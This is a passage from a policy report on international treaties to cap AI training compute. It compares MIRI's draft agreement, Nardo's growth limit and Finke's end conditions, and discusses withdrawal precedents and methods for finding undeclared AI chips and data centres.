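The last column is more useful. Nobody has trained a model with anything like 10³² FLOP, so the largest five-year figures do not describe any real model. MIRI's estimate also measures how quickly developers match a level that somebody has already reached. Under a cap, nobody could do a larger run for others to imitate, so catching up might slow once developers had matched the best existing models.

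Some researchers think the high estimates are wrong even about the past. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its figure an overestimate, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the tests. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) collects three estimates of three to four times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that almost all the evidence suggests the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold.

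A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The gains from both depend on scale, so developers may have benefited largely because their runs were growing about fourfold a year. If so, the gains would shrink once runs stopped growing. This is the best reason to think a fixed cap would hold up better than in the table, although the finding rests partly on extrapolation and developers would keep the methods they already have.

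The estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that a cap on training FLOP, without any other rule, would slow progress to a little over half its former speed, and that progress would continue from a lower starting point. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training FLOP held constant, better methods alone would still add about 0.3 a year.

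Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many FLOP each year. If algorithmic progress also cuts the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, the cost of training it would fall by a factor of 3.9 a year. A model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $1,100 after five years, which a hobbyist could afford.

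### A limit on growth

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed limiting how fast the largest training run may grow instead of fixing its maximum size. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year means annual growth of 58%. Training runs were then growing by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly threefold. Nardo set the limit for 2022 at 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ for 2026, 10²⁵ for 2027 and 10²⁶ for 2032. On this schedule, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until March 2029, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not be allowed until the middle of 2035.

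The proposal imitates the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming below 2°C, a simple number that people with different motives can support. Nardo thought society needs five to ten years to absorb a change as large as ChatGPT, and that faster growth would therefore bring little benefit. Nardo chose a starting year that had already ended, for much the same reason that the ozone negotiators chose 1986. If the schedule started on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would gain by delaying the talks.

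Nardo would also correct for algorithmic progress. If an innovation cuts the FLOP needed for a given performance by some factor, the FLOP count of every model that uses it would be multiplied by that factor. With threefold progress a year, the limit on real FLOP would fall by almost half each year, because the permitted total would grow by a factor of 1.58 while each real FLOP would count three times as much as the year before. Without the correction, the effective compute of the largest legal run (its real FLOP adjusted for algorithmic progress) would grow almost fivefold a year.

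A growth limit would require someone to decide how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A company would argue for the low end and its rivals for the high end. A growth limit also serves only some of the reasons for wanting a limit. It gives workers and institutions time to adapt, but if the permitted growth eventually leads to a superintelligence that nobody can control, the limit only delays it.

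### What a FLOP count misses

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that larger runs and better algorithms together improve models as much as a tenfold annual increase in FLOP would, and that post-training and similar enhancements raise this to more than thirtyfold. Physical FLOP grew about 4.5-fold a year, so a cap that froze physical FLOP would still leave annual gains equivalent to a more than sixfold increase.

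MIRI's separate ceiling on post-training covers part of this. But it applies to each run separately, and Scher and colleagues do not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up, so a developer might split a long run into several shorter ones to stay under it. Nardo's measure avoids this by adding up all the FLOP used on a model since its weights were random, including the FLOP used on any earlier model it was built from. A treaty could easily adopt the same rule.

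Computing is harder to count for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model acquires much of the stronger one's ability for far fewer FLOP. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the FLOP of the final run do not reflect all the computing behind them. If a training cap allowed existing models to stay in use, developers could distill from dozens of them, some trained with hundreds of times more FLOP than the cap would permit for a new model. Under MIRI's proposal, inspectors would see the training data of any run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse one that relied on a stronger model's outputs, but they would not see smaller runs.

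None of the drafts counts the computing that a model uses while it works on a problem. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of a series of models that use much more of this computing, and Scher and colleagues call this an early sign that developers may come to depend less on large training runs. In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. Governments would have to reassess this for the much more capable models of late 2026. If they concluded that using those models could speed up the work substantially, a treaty on training alone would no longer be enough.

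### Restricting research

MIRI's draft deals with algorithmic progress by restricting the research behind it. Article VIII covers four kinds of work:

- Methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the FLOP it needs.
- Methods of training across scattered sites, or of staying under the thresholds, that would help someone evade monitoring.
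- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The Coalition Technical Body would label each research topic as controlled, meaning that governments must monitor the work, or banned. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be a sign that someone had broken the research rules.

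The alternative is to keep lowering the cap. If training efficiency triples each year, the parties would have to reduce a cap of 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years to hold abilities steady, and sixteen H100s can reach that in three days. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 can reach in a day and a half. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They also worry about sudden jumps in progress, which would give little warning, and about different approaches to AI that may need few chips.

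Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and usually a bad idea. Deciding what to restrict is also difficult. The Montreal Protocol listed chemicals by name, but officials applying Article VIII would have to judge whether an idea would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. A better way to train a medical model might also improve a chatbot. If Epoch AI is right that most progress may come from better data, the rule would also have to cover people who collect and clean data. MIRI's definition of methods includes this work, which makes the ban broader than the phrase "AI algorithms" suggests.

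The rule would also conflict with freedom of speech and scientific publication. Since 1946, American law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI methods would affect far more people, because much of the field's work has been public for decades.

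Enforcement depends on how many people could do the banned work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them are critical, which is few enough to watch. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A law would probably end most large-scale research, since companies need to hire, publish and raise money. It would do much less to stop a small group with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit such a group would be hard to find.

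Scientists have sometimes accepted limits of this kind voluntarily. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines they had helped to write for combining DNA from different organisms. The guidelines ruled out some especially dangerous experiments but left the rest of the field open. A ban on improving general-purpose AI would stop the main work of many AI researchers, so they would be less likely to agree to it.

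The case for the ban depends on how fast algorithms would improve under a cap, which is disputed. If they kept improving severalfold a year, a treaty without research restrictions would fail within a few years. If progress comes mostly from larger runs, a cap would slow it anyway, and the ban would be a heavy restriction for a small gain. A milder rule would keep the approved list for declared runs and leave other research free. This would stop large companies from openly using new methods, but anyone who trained a model in secret or left the treaty could still use them.

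### Limiting abilities instead

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when a dangerous model might already be impossible to contain.

Tests of a model's abilities are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score significantly, and that testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the British government, has said that the tests cannot certify that a system is safe. The researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for instance, is much easier than helping an untrained person make a weapon. He suggests more convincing tests, such as a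 controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one with the model's help, but such trials take much longer.

Miotti and Wasil would reverse the burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a model is safe. Ideally, a developer would explain how its system reaches its conclusions. They acknowledge that nobody can do this yet. A government that applied the requirement literally would have to refuse every application, so in practice a regulator would have to rely on broader estimates of risk.

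Other measures are no better. The number of weights in a model rises with its training FLOP but is harder to monitor, and there is no objective measure of the quality of training data. PauseAI's threshold combines 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of weights, and whether developers expect the model to surpass GPT-4. PauseAI admits that abilities are hard to predict and that the last criterion may be hard to enforce.

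FLOP are the easiest of these measures to verify, because inspectors can calculate them from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Tests of a model's abilities measure danger most directly, but two governments could argue indefinitely over a result. FLOP track danger well only while algorithms and data stay the same. A treaty could use FLOP to decide which models to test and the test results to decide what happens to them, as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would. But nobody would test the models below the threshold, and these become more capable every year. MIRI's proposed monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would help, because testing those models would show officials how capable a model trained with a given number of FLOP can now be.

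## Who could change the limit, and when would it end?

As algorithms improve each year, a fixed cap would allow more capable models, so the parties to a treaty would need a quick way to change it. They would also have to agree on when the limit should end and what happens if one of them wants to leave sooner. Researchers have paid less attention to these rules than to the limit itself. MIRI's draft agreement covers in some detail how to change the limit, and Finke's paper concentrates on how it might end.

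### Two governments and a technical body

Scher and colleagues divide authority between the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus, so either could block a proposal. It would set policy, adopt a budget funded by its members, and appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. It could invite other parties to its discussions and share sensitive information with them, but they could not vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

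The draft provides three ways to change the rules:

- **Technical changes.** The Director-General proposes a new definition, safeguard or FLOP threshold, and either Council member can veto it.
- **Emergency changes.** If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.
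- **Amendments.** The Council can rewrite the articles themselves by consensus, and the new text then binds every party.

To decide when a threshold needs changing, the technical body would test legally trained models and watch for new prompting methods that make old models perform much better. All the parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, compared with every five years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention. The review conference would not be able to change anything. Parties not on the Council could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them.

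The draft doesn't specify whether a Council member could veto an emergency change during the thirty days. If a member could veto it at once, the emergency power would do little more than warn two governments. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General could reissue a change that had lapsed. If this could be done repeatedly, one official could control the limit indefinitely.

The power would matter most for small runs. Either government could already stop a run above 10²² FLOP by having its inspectors refuse approval. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need approval, so if a new method suddenly made them dangerous, only a lower monitoring threshold would bring them under control.

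Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. The rule does protect the written numbers, but if the Council were deadlocked over the monitoring threshold, better algorithms would keep loosening it in practice, and a government that wanted a looser limit would get one without persuading the others.

One possible remedy is to copy the Montreal Protocol, whose last cut in CFCs was to happen automatically unless the parties voted to stop it. An AI treaty could lower its thresholds by an agreed factor each year unless the Council decided otherwise, so a deadlock would tighten the limit. Governments would still have to agree on the factor, which would be hard because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. If the factor were too high, monitoring would soon extend to ordinary computers.

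### Speed against legitimacy

An adjustment under the Montreal Protocol takes at least a year from formal proposal to legal effect. Over a year, the FLOP needed to train a given model would fall to a third if algorithmic progress is threefold, and to a sixth if it is sixfold. Yearly adjustments could keep up with steady progress if each one allowed for the year ahead. They would be too slow for a sudden jump like the invention of the transformer, but the Director-General in MIRI's proposed agreement could act the same day.

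The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as a possible model, has a simplified procedure for technical changes. The convention's council can recommend a change, which takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, all the parties must decide. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add that family of chemicals to the convention's lists. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack.

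The Montreal Protocol does better than MIRI's draft on legitimacy because any party can propose an adjustment, every party can vote, and no state has a veto. Under the draft, France and India would have to obey amendments they had no vote on, or leave and lose their AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easiest to adapt when few governments must approve changes. They model the Council on the "NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. The Council is closer to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, whose vetoes have often stopped the Security Council from acting.

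A council of the United States and China could act quickly only while both governments agreed. A treaty could keep the council's emergency power but require a vote of all the parties to make any change permanent, which would give other states a say without slowing the first response. The two governments would probably resist this, because a majority of states that train no frontier models could then set the limit on American and Chinese models.

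### Could the limit end because it had worked?

Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement for good a termination condition. He imagines raising the cap in steps, and a high enough cap would amount to having no agreement. The parties in his agreement are the NATO states and China. He assumes they cannot switch off one another's chips, so the main deterrent to cheating is damage to their reputations.

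Finke looked for precedents in eight treaties or families of treaties: START and its successors, the Washington Naval Treaty, the NPT, the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the ozone treaties. None of them sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Their provisions on ending mostly cover how a state can leave before then.

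This finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because most of these treaties were meant to last. Nobody would want to lift a ban on biological weapons because it had succeeded. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Finke did not survey, is a closer precedent. It scheduled some sanctions to end eight years after its adoption or when the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, whichever came first. But it was a political agreement, not a treaty, and the United States left it in 2018, before either condition was met.

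Finke proposes four criteria for a good relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy** means that the parties can meet the condition only if the danger has really fallen, even though companies would try to satisfy it on paper and opponents of AI might try to block it.
- **Verifiability** means that everyone can tell whether the parties have met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty** means that each state keeps enough freedom to change its mind, without which it might not join or might cheat.
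- **Precedent** means that something similar has worked before.

He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options.

| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
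| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global project to develop AI | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgement, and some look generous. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, although he notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause incidents on purpose. A few years without incidents under a cap would show little about what more capable models would do without one.

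A fixed end date for the limit is easy to check, but companies that expected the limit to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. If states developed advanced AI together in a global project, developers could slow down without losing to competitors. But if the treaty required a particular state to join before the limit could end, that state could prolong the limit by staying out.

Progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option graded high for accuracy. Finke describes several ways to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the limit, but governments might be more or less cautious than the experts. The council could instead publish a list of unsolved problems, like the one for the Millennium Prizes in mathematics. One problem might be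 to prove mathematically that an AI system meets its safety requirements, which many developers consider impossible in practice. Another might be to explain all of a capable model's outputs using concepts people can understand.

Tests of resistance to misuse can mislead, as Finke's example shows, though they look easier to write into a treaty. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. In a later public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the first result would have been too confident in the model's protections.

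### Five years or no end date

Finke doesn't choose among these measures and thinks none would be enough alone. He would leave the choice to the new organisation, which would spend the limit's first five years working out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to approve the conditions, because an organisation acting alone might make them too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

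MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after several things have happened:

- Researchers have built up a record, over years, of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend).
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
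- An internationally monitored project is ready to develop AI cautiously.

Governments could add other requirements, such as plans for mass unemployment, but these conditions appear only in the discussion around the draft, not in its articles. To lift the limit, the Council would have to change the rules by consensus. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they fear it would be too short.

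The two proposals differ most in what happens if the parties disagree. Under Finke's proposal, a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait at most seven years. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States or China could keep the limit in place for decades by refusing to lift it, perhaps only because the other stood to gain more from AI. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will prefer MIRI's rule, but a government that is unsure would find it much harder to sign an agreement it cannot end.

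The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a compromise between a permanent treaty and one that expires. Its Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. A majority of the parties could choose either, but the text did not give them the option of letting the treaty lapse. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely and promised regular reviews and progress on disarmament. An AI treaty could require a similar conference after five years to decide only how long to extend the treaty.

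Ending the limit suddenly would also be dangerous. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for five years, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest with a published estimate, would achieve as much as a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Developers could make that jump as soon as the cap ended, whereas Finke's gradual increases would let them test each generation of models before training the next.

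### How states have left earlier treaties

Under international law, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Most arms treaties therefore include one. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by the European Society of International Law, quotes the NPT's clause. A party may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe those events. The ABM Treaty and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, have similar clauses.

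| Treaty | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone on 31 December 1936 |
| NPT | Three months | North Korea announced in January 2003 that it would leave the next day |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002 |
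| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Six months | The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left in August |
| New START | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 without withdrawing, and the treaty expired in February 2026 |

The large powers that withdrew respected the notice period, but they used it to prepare. Japan's navy was already studying much larger battleships when the government gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the treaty's limit of 35,000 tons. The United States started work on missile silos in Alaska two days after the ABM Treaty ended. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, it tested a type of missile that treaty had banned. Research and planning had been legal under these treaties, so the notice period delayed only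 construction and testing.

North Korea avoided most of its notice period for leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of notice remained. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Russia's suspension of New START shows that a state can stop cooperating without formally leaving a treaty. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and Russia justified the step by accusing the United States of breaking the rules. A fixed term can also leave a gap between agreements, as when START expired in December 2009 and New START did not enter into force until February 2011. A fourteen-month gap would matter much more for AI, because a developer could complete several large training runs in that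 time.

Withdrawal rules can delay a country's exit until the government that wanted it is nearly out of office. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required twelve months' notice (Huikuri, 2023). The United States left in November 2020, and President Biden brought it back 107 days later. When President Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year bar had expired and only the twelve months' notice applied.

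### Should it be easy to leave?

Governments are more likely to join a treaty if they know they can leave it. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes a withdrawal clause as insurance in case other members leave or circumstances change. It adds that a long notice period reassures the remaining members, because nobody can suddenly leave to exploit their restraint. But such a long period might deter a government from joining if it fears having to respond quickly to a rival.

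Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. Finke's proposed notice of four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so most of them require longer.

Finke chose four months for an emergency in which a state outside the treaty has bought enough chips for a run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The parties would need time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If no outside state could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over later withdrawals. The naval treaty is weak support, because any party could end it, though not before the end of 1936.

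A four-month notice period would do less to protect the parties from one another. A member that already owned 100,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's cap within three hours of leaving, without building anything. The other members would have only the notice period to persuade it to stay or to prepare their own response.

MIRI's draft requires a withdrawing state to give twelve months' notice. During that time, the state must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to train or use dangerous AI. It must also place its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment under the Council's control or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. After withdrawing, the state could face the same measures as any other non-party.

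These terms would probably keep most small countries from leaving, since many of them could not replace the chips. They would be much less likely to stop the United States or China. A government determined to build a superintelligence before its rival would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, and a government unsure about the treaty might refuse to sign on those terms.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger options. The United States and China could install switches to permanently shut down each other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The parties could also move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Each option would make a sudden exit harder, but would also expose a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces to disruption by a foreign government in a dispute unrelated to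 AI.

A milder rule might get both governments to sign. A departing state could keep its chips but would have to accept inspections and buy no more chips for twelve months. Monitoring could also continue after it left. The Energy Charter Treaty, as Huikuri notes, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws, and an AI treaty could similarly keep inspecting chips that a state had acquired as a member. A government could still expel the inspectors, but doing so would be a clear warning. The twelve-month delay would also leave time for talks like those in June 1993, when North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it took effect.

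## How could states find undeclared chips and training runs?

Inspectors can check what a data centre is doing only if they know where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling advanced AI and finds that they focus more on watching known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power, because small sites leave few traces. Unlike the Chinese foam factories, data centres also don't release a gas that reveals their location.

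*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets two standards for detecting cheating. Detection should be early enough that other states learn of the cheating before it brings any meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that they would very probably learn of it. American officials discussed similar warning signs in 1946, when planning how to control nuclear energy.

### How many chips a secret run would need

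If an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, it performs about 3.15 × 10²² FLOP in a year. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that number gives the number of chips needed to finish it in a year. The chip alone draws up to 700 watts, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW), or one kilowatt per chip.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for one year | Power | What might give it away |
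|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 32 kilowatts | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 0.3 MW | The same, and on-site inspections |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 3.2 MW | The same, and perhaps satellite images |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 | 16 MW | All of these, and electricity records |

The last column follows the ratings that Scher and colleagues give each source of information in an appendix to MIRI's draft. A developer that rushed a training run would be easier to catch, since finishing in three months takes four times as many chips and four times as much power as finishing in a year.

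Thirty-two H100s fit in four servers and draw less power than a fast charger for electric cars. Missing a run of that size would do little harm at first, because dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP already exist. Missing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much more serious, and 3,200 chips are close to the limit of what outsiders can see.

Better algorithms would make the search harder every year. If the FLOP needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three annually, a secret project could match today's run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with fewer than 10,000 chips after five months, fewer than 1,000 after two and a half years, and sixteen after a little over six years. This decline is a practical argument for MIRI's proposed ban on research, although a state willing to hide chips might also hide research.

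### Satellite images and electricity bills

Large sites are hard to hide because of their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but removing their heat takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks odd. But a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

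In 2025, Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that. One of the four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, which is the power a one-year training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would draw. Four sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may do better than a researcher with public images.

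Electricity records can also help, because data centres draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. However, cryptocurrency mines, chip factories and paper mills also draw steady power. Foreign inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, whereas they could use satellite images without anyone's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every site with unusually high demand, including aluminium smelters, in case an owner has secretly converted one into a data centre.

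Inspectors could visit all the large data centres, since a 2023 estimate put the number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 MW, which is too many to search without a reason for suspicion. Public lists of data centres would be only a starting point, because FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that they vary in completeness and accuracy. It recommends satellite images as an independent check.

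These methods work less well when a state tries to hide its chips, for example by disguising a site as ordinary industry or scattering the chips among many buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Why MIRI draws the line at sixteen chips

Because outsiders cannot see small sites, MIRI's draft would require any cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility, whatever its owner uses it for. Like the ballast-tank rule for oil tankers, this regulates equipment instead of behaviour, so inspectors who found one outside a declared facility would not have to prove that it had trained a forbidden model.

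Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together on the same task. Two standard servers with eight H100s each may stay in a university basement, but a third in the same building would break the limit. The university would then have to move its servers to a monitored data centre, though it could still own them and use them remotely. The draft also bars owners from splitting up a cluster or moving chips from site to site to avoid the rule.

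The 16-chip threshold follows from the training cap, because a cluster of that size would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues consider impractically slow. If negotiators raised the cap to 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the two-year training time, they could leave clusters of up to about 1,600 chips unmonitored.

Critics argue that a limit of sixteen chips is far too low. Sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and they have too little memory to train a model of that size. Runs that large have not yet caused a catastrophe, and 64 chips would take about 25 years to match one even if better methods cut the FLOP needed tenfold, so a limit of 64 might seem safe enough.

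MIRI's cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, not 5 × 10²⁶, and 64 H100s would reach it in six months. At the rate MIRI assumes, methods would also improve tenfold in only about two years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how large a run is safe. Anyone who accepts the cap has good reason to accept a cluster limit near sixteen H100s, but the limit will seem needlessly strict to anyone who thinks 10²⁶ FLOP is safe.

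The limit is also hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. They plan to start monitoring clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest would take up to two years. Yet Article V of their draft gives each state only 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. By their own estimate, even a state acting in good faith could miss the deadline for its smallest clusters.

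### Counting chips instead of buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips more than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly link several sites into one. The chips also pass through few hands. An inventory could rest on a simple subtraction:

unaccounted chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed under supervision

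Under MIRI's draft, owners must report all clusters above the limit, and these reports provide the declared total. Each state gives the treaty body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days. It must also announce any planned transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, because an owner could otherwise report good chips as scrap.

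Officials would check the register against the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues think that even a secret government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of these records, which would protect commercial secrets but make careful forgeries harder to spot.

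For new chips, Article VI would have monitors follow production from the memory and processor factories through packaging and testing to installation in a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. It let each side watch the gates of a former missile factory for up to thirteen years, weigh large vehicles leaving the site, and x-ray some of them. A chip is much easier to carry out of a factory than a missile, so monitors would need access to a chip factory's production records as well as its gates.

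Governments would also have to find the chips that factories have already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will still matter as new production grows, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. Delay makes both tasks larger, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped enough chips of one type to match the computing power of 2 million H100s.

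### The chips that are missing

Researchers have attempted a rough inventory of AI chips from public data. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

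A million H100s would be enough for about sixty one-year runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if someone gathered them. Many of the missing chips may belong to universities and firms that do not publish what they buy, and governments could order sellers to name their customers. But small errors matter in an inventory this large. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a mistake that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Even an inventory that was 99% complete would miss about 200,000 chips.

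Smuggling has made the records less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations:

- **Diversion.** Indictments and press investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that were allegedly diverted or missing. Epoch AI discounted doubtful allegations and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which gave a total of about 530,000.
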